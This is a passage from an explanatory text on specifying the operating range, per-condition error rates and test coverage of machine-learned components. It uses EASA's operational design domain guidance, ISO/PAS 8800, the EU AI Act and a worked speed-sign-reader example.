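These substitutes give some information about names and words but little about kinds of task, and neither they nor a corpus search can show what a model practised in reinforcement learning. Fitting a gate to a new task's data, as Ben-Kish and colleagues did, requires a sample of those data, and for a closed model only the developer has one.

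## What a usable stated envelope has to contain

Callers rarely have a model's training data, so the developer has to write the stated envelope. The developer can either train the model and then describe what the data covered, or fix the range first and collect data to match it.

### Describing the data or choosing them

The two ways can produce different documents for the same sign reader. Engineers who describe existing data find drives in Germany between April and September and record that. The description is accurate but omits that customers also drive in January. Engineers who start from the range would write "German public roads, all year, day and night", compare this with their images, and find the winter gap while they can still send out cars to collect more.

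Describing the data afterwards is the only option when nobody can collect more. Regulators of safety-critical equipment prefer the description to come first. In a concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has applicants first define the operational domain, which is the set of conditions in which the whole system has to work. They then refine it into an operational design domain (ODD) for the machine-learned component.

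The operational design domain (ODD) lists parameters and their ranges, and the range of one parameter can depend on the value of another. Some parameters describe the sensor, such as a camera's contrast or blur. Others, such as weather, must be defined in words, and experts review those definitions along with the numbers. Applicants collect data "in accordance with the defined ODD". They must also specify how the system will monitor the ODD in operation and detect out-of-distribution inputs.

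In practice the two orders mix. EASA expects engineers to revise the ODD during training, and they may make it narrower than the operational domain so that it covers only conditions where the model performs well enough. A narrower range improves the reported accuracy, as it does for chemical models, but here the original operational domain stays on record. If the aircraft has to land in fog and the ODD excludes fog, anyone who compares the two domains can see that something else must handle fog.

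The guidance follows two joint projects between EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that works on autonomous flight. The first, in 2020, examined the use of neural networks on board aircraft. Their *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) reports on the second, which developed "learning assurance", the evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The 2024 edition only adds an appendix on graphics processors to the original.

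None of this guidance is binding yet. Issue 02 of the concept paper dates from March 2024 and leaves out reinforcement learning and models that keep learning after approval. EASA (2026) lists two later steps in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities: a November 2025 proposal for detailed specifications and a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper from June 2026. EASA says the proposed issue adds reinforcement learning, and it gave the public ten weeks to comment.

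EASA's guidance requires test data to cover the whole ODD with "the necessary level of completeness" but does not explain how to show that it does, as Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, proposed describing an ODD through the data a component receives, whereas makers of self-driving cars usually describe theirs through driving scenarios.

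For road vehicles, the closest document is ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It treats a dataset much like software, with its own requirements, design, verification and maintenance. The older ISO 21448 also requires datasets that approximate the real world well, but Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, note that it gives no practical guidance on how to collect them.

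The EU's AI Act regulates both the data and the user instructions for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 10 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical setting and other circumstances of use where the purpose requires it. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to state the accuracy that the provider tested, known circumstances that could affect it, the system's expected lifetime and, where appropriate, specifications for the input data.

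Article 13 comes close to requiring a stated envelope, but it does not require error rates by condition or a membership check. It also applies to cars and aircraft only indirectly, because the Act leaves them to their own safety legislation, which must take these requirements into account. EASA proposed its specifications in response to that part of the Act.

*Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) automates the second order. A developer describes a text-processing function, such as sorting emails into "immediate" and "wait", in ordinary language. Larger models then write several thousand example inputs with answers, and these examples train a small add-on for a compact language model. This takes about a minute, after which the function runs without the larger models. On a set of difficult specifications, the resulting functions answered correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with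 22.4% for a faster method that predicts the add-on without this training. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human labels in 97.7% of 128 cases.

The finished file includes the written specification, so the description stays with the model. But "sort emails by urgency" does not list the kinds of email on which the function works. The larger models choose the example inputs, so the range is again implicit in the data. Accuracy also depends on which models write the examples. With the same number of examples, it was 74.6% when one smaller model wrote them all and 85.1% when a larger model wrote a third of them. A developer who starts from a written range therefore still has to measure how the resulting function performs.

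### What practitioners find hard

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people with experience of machine learning in critical systems, mostly in the car industry. They identified 17 challenges in six groups:

- missing guidelines for selecting data
- an unclear design domain
- unsuitable safety standards
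- missing conditions for checks during use
- models whose decisions nobody can explain
- the computing cost of monitoring

Six of the ten interviewees said that requirements for data variety or criteria for completeness were missing. One asked what shares of the data should cover darkness, rain and snow. Another had agreed with colleagues to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and then asked what that meant. Three said that the design domain itself was unclear. One of the 17 challenges is that the domain depends on which data happen to be available, so engineers who meant to define it first end up describing their data.

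A stated envelope could help when a supplier keeps its model private, because the supplier can publish error rates by condition without publishing the model. One interviewee could not look inside a model because the supplier did not want to reveal the details.

The longer version of the study, *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2024), includes a survey of six experts, who all agreed that requirements engineers need new ways to specify variety and completeness. Ten interviews and six survey responses can show which difficulties exist but not how common they are. The interviews also predate ISO/PAS 8800.

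### An envelope for the sign reader

The table is a sample envelope for the sign reader. Its figures are invented, but they agree with the test results used earlier.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input and preprocessing | 224 × 224 pixels; colours in the order red, green, blue; values from 0 to 255; reduced in size by averaging; five test images with the expected scores |
| Conditions | Germany, April to September; daylight or dusk; dry or light rain; printed sign 10 to 60 metres away; roadworks in daylight only |
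| Reference sample | 10,000 unlabelled images with ten recorded quantities; in any 1,000 new images, no quantity may differ from the sample by more than 0.1 |
| Error by condition | 1% in daylight, 21% at dusk, with intervals |
| Membership check | Flags 5% of ordinary images; misses 15% of snow-covered signs, 40% of signs in fog and 94% of signs at roadworks |
| Right answers | Kilometres per hour under German rules; expires on 30 September 2028, or earlier if the rules change |
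| Outside the range | Returns "no answer"; the car shows no limit and the driver decides |
| Not tested | Snow, night, tunnels, electronic signs, stickers, other countries |

If the envelope doesn't state the preprocessing, a caller can feed the model correct photographs in the wrong form. If a program stores colours in the order blue, green, red and the model was trained on red, green, blue, every array still has the right shape, but the red ring on a speed-limit sign turns blue. The model still returns a limit without an error message, but it is wrong more often. Running the five test images exposes the mistake within seconds, because the scores won't match the expected ones. EASA also requires applicants to specify the preprocessing for both development and operation.

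Listing the conditions keeps the sign reader from being sold to a driver in Norway. The entry also has to list the combinations of conditions that were tested. If it listed "daylight or dusk" and "roadworks" separately, a road-maintenance firm would wrongly assume that the model had passed tests on roadworks at dusk. Many of these conditions are easy to check without the image, since the car's clock gives the month and satellite navigation gives the country. A country check would also stop British signs in miles per hour, which can pass every check on the images themselves.

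Words such as "dusk" or "light rain" can mean different things to the developer and the caller, and the reference sample removes the ambiguity. The distance in the table is the largest gap, at any value, between the share of reference images and the share of the caller's images that fall below that value. For example, if 30% of the reference images and 45% of the caller's images are darker than some level of brightness, the gap is at least 0.15, which is above the threshold of 0.1, so the caller's images fail. For 1,000 independent images that do match the sample, the gap stays below about 0.045 in 95% of cases, so this threshold gives almost no false alarms. Chemists use leverage for a similar purpose, and map-makers use the area of applicability.

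The sample can also reveal a change that nobody listed, such as a tinted windscreen that darkens every image. Heyn and colleagues give a simpler version, in which a data requirement sets a minimum brightness and a monitor raises an alarm when images fall below it. But the sample does not protect against familiar values in new combinations, because each recorded quantity is compared separately.

Overall accuracy hides weak conditions, so the errors need a row for each condition:

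| Condition | Test images | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 2.7% to 3.3% |
| Daylight | 9,000 | 90 | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Daylight, roadworks | 60 | 9 | 15% | 8% to 26% |
| Dusk | 1,000 | 210 | 21% | 19% to 24% |

Without the dusk row, the haulage firm would rely on the overall figure of 3%. Without the roadworks row, the good daylight figure would hide the shortcut that ties motorways to a limit of 120. Without the intervals, a caller would trust the roadworks figure as much as the daylight figure, although the roadworks figure is based on 60 images. After retraining, the developer can keep the conditions but has to measure the error rates and the figures for the membership check again.

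If a membership check is listed without miss rates, callers may treat every accepted image as safe. Detector error rates depend heavily on which unfamiliar images arrive, so the entry has to name the kinds of shift each rate covers. If 100 of 1,000 photographs show snow-covered signs and the check misses 15% of such images, about 15 get through, so snow causes at most about 15 wrong readings. The 94% miss rate for roadworks means the check is nearly useless there.

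The envelope should also report the check's drawbacks. Heyn's interviewees said that cars have little computing power to spare for a monitor, and that a second check lowers the share of objects the system correctly detects. One objected to projects in which safety "is now moved from the model to the monitor".

The entry on right answers covers a change that unlabelled samples cannot reveal. If Germany introduced a speed limit of 110 km/h, the model could not return it, because it has only eight possible answers. With an expiry date, somebody has to look at fresh labelled images even when nothing seems wrong. EASA's guidance includes timeliness among its data requirements, meaning confidence that the data still apply during the period of intended use.

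The entry for behaviour outside the range has to cover the caller as well as the model. Suppose the sign reader returns "no answer" for a blurred sign and the car's software treats this as "no limit". The car then speeds up even though the model abstained correctly. Meyer's rule that either the caller or the routine must handle abnormal inputs applies here, and the envelope records which of them does.

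The last item separates conditions in which the model failed from conditions that nobody tried. Without it, a caller who finds no mention of stickers cannot tell whether the model handles them. EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants a similar question, "What should the system not be used for?"

### How many tests the error rates need

If a model is wrong with probability p on each independent test, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 4.9%. A model that passes 300 tests without an error therefore has an error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If one error occurs, the developer needs 473 tests in total to support the same claim. A sign reader with an error rate of 3% would pass 300 tests in a row about once in 9,300 attempts.

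Suppose the envelope has ten conditions that are either present or absent, such as rain, dusk and roadworks. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 300 times takes 307,200 images. Repeated frames of one sign don't count as separate tests, so a car would have to pass a great many different signs.

Even this many tests would wrongly pass some combinations and wrongly fail others. If the true error rate were 1% in every combination, about 50 of the 1,024 would pass by luck. If it were 0.1%, well within the target, about 265 would show at least one error and fail.

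Covering only pairs of values takes far fewer tests. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has four possible values (rain and dusk, rain without dusk, and so on), which gives 180 cases. Six combinations can cover them all. The first contains none of the ten conditions. Each condition is present in three of the other five combinations, and no two conditions have the same three, which is possible because there are exactly ten ways to choose three from five. Any two groups of three out of five overlap, so any two conditions are present together at least once. Because their groups differ, each is also present without the other at least once. Both are absent in the first combination.

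| Plan | Images | Combinations tested | Result if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 307,200 | 1,024 | Error below 1% in each combination |
| Six combinations that cover all pairs | 1,800 | 6 | Error below 1% in those six |
| Images spread at random over all combinations | 1,200 | about 707 | Average error below about 1% for each pair of values |

The second plan leaves the other 1,018 combinations unmeasured. It finds a fault that needs two conditions at once, such as rain and dusk, as long as the other conditions don't hide it. It can miss a fault that needs three, because its six combinations contain at most 720 of the 960 ways to choose three conditions and their values.

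The third plan bounds averages, so it can miss a single bad combination. Each of the 1,024 combinations has a 31% chance of receiving no image. Pair coverage is a reasonable minimum when nobody knows which conditions interact. If engineers suspect a particular combination, such as roadworks at dusk, they should give it its own 300 tests.

Some combinations cannot occur, and removing them saves tests. Sahu and Carlan measure how well a test set covers combinations of conditions, which can help identify new cases to collect. These might include a sunny scene with snow and a rainbow, so they recommend filtering the cases by how likely each is and how hard it would be to collect. They also argue that a good addition to a test set should initially lower measured performance, because it exposes weaknesses that the old images did not.

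Stefani and colleagues remove impossible cases more systematically for VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. Four of its inputs, divided into 100, 32, 32 and 60 intervals, make 6.1 million combinations. In their case study, they used a single interval for the other aircraft's vertical speed. They also excluded encounters that the laws of motion make harmless, such as those in which the aircraft are too far apart in height to collide in the time left. The method shrank the space to be checked by roughly 60% and listed the regions that still needed tests.

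Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered if it contains at least one test. One successful test shows only that the error rate for that combination is below 95%, with 95% confidence. The argument for using so few tests is that the component probably behaves similarly on neighbouring combinations, which is more plausible for two heights 30 feet apart than for photographs with and without snow. They describe coverage as a prerequisite for correct behaviour, not a guarantee of it.

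### Passing results from one component to the next

The sign reader rarely receives images straight from the camera. Suppose another network, the sign finder, finds signs in the full picture and cuts out the 224 × 224 image that the reader receives. In Hoare's scheme, the finder's postcondition has to imply the reader's precondition. With trained components, the finder's outputs have to fall within the reader's stated envelope, so the finder's envelope needs an entry describing its outputs, such as how far off-centre the signs are.

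The reader's developers may have tested it on images cropped by hand, with the sign in the middle. If the total variation distance between those images and the finder's is 0.05, the reader's error rate on the finder's images is at most 5 percentage points higher than in its tests. If the finder fails on 2% of signs and the reader's tested error rate is 3%, the whole chain fails on at most 2 + 3 + 5 = 10% of signs. In a chain of ten components, each with an error rate of 1% and a distance of 0.01 at its input, the bound is 20%.

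The total variation distance between two sets of images is usually impossible to estimate from realistic samples, so the 0.05 would have to come from knowledge of how the finder works. The promise is also only an average over all images. If the whole difference occurs at dusk, and dusk images make up a tenth of the total, the distance for dusk images alone is 0.5, and the bound guarantees the haulage firm almost nothing.

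A narrower distance is easier to measure but needs an extra assumption. Suppose the finder's images are like the hand-cut ones except that the sign is 4 pixels off-centre on average. If tests show that each pixel adds at most 0.5 percentage points to the reader's error rate, the total is at most 2 points. This limit holds only if position is the only difference, so it doesn't cover images where the finder also cuts off part of the sign.

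An improvement to one component can make the next one look worse. Suppose the old finder delivers 10,000 signs and the reader gets 97% of them right. A better finder also detects 2,000 distant signs, and the reader gets 70% of those right. The reader now reads 11,100 signs correctly instead of 9,700, but its accuracy falls to 92.5% and its errors rise from 300 to 900, even though the reader has not changed. Whoever updates the finder therefore has to check the new images against the reader's reference sample and repeat the reader's tests.

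Ordinary code between the components can catch some errors. In one of the applications that Deng and colleagues built, a trained function turns an instruction such as "jump twice, then dance" into a short program for an animated character, and ordinary code checks the program before running it. The function produced the expected structure for 43 of 44 test instructions, which is consistent with a true success rate as low as 88%. A check on the form of the output can reject an invalid program, but it accepts a valid program for the wrong dance. It would also accept a reading of 80 from a sign that shows 30.

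Deng and colleagues measured accuracy for single functions, not whole chains. If five functions each succeeded 83.6% of the time, independently, all five would succeed only 41% of the time. The example is pessimistic because the 83.6% comes from deliberately difficult specifications, but it shows why each hand-over needs its own test.

### Incomplete lists

Any stated envelope will leave something out. The sample envelope does not mention a sign that hangs at an angle after a storm, or a bus with a speed-limit sticker on its back, and adding these would still leave other cases out. A tidy document may also make callers trust the model too much, and EASA (2026) warns that people can over-trust the outputs of AI systems even without one.

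Even a partial envelope makes claims that a caller can test. "Wrong on 19% to 24% of signs at dusk" can be checked against the caller's own data, whereas "trained on German road data" is compatible with any error rate. If a haulage firm labels 200 dusk images and finds that the component misread 70 of them (35%), the claim is almost certainly false for its lorries, and the firm can show this to the developer. A program can check other conditions, such as location. If the envelope covers only Germany, a log entry from Norway shows that the component was used outside it.

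The envelope also determines who has to act after an error. If the car was in Norway, the caller broke a condition. If every listed condition held and errors were more frequent than stated, the developer is at fault and, under Meyer's No Hidden Clauses rule, cannot add "except tilted signs" afterwards. The developer can add that exception to the next version, along with the test results. Sahu and Carlan treat the remaining gap similarly. They put a monitor in front of the untested inputs, measure the remaining risk by the inputs that pass the monitor and still cause errors, and add those inputs to the next test set.

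This reply is weaker for rare failures. If tilted signs make up one image in 100,000 and the model misreads all of them, they add 0.001 percentage points to the error rate, and a caller's test of a few hundred images will almost certainly miss them. The failures would be discovered only if drivers reported wrong readings or the developer deliberately collected images of tilted signs.
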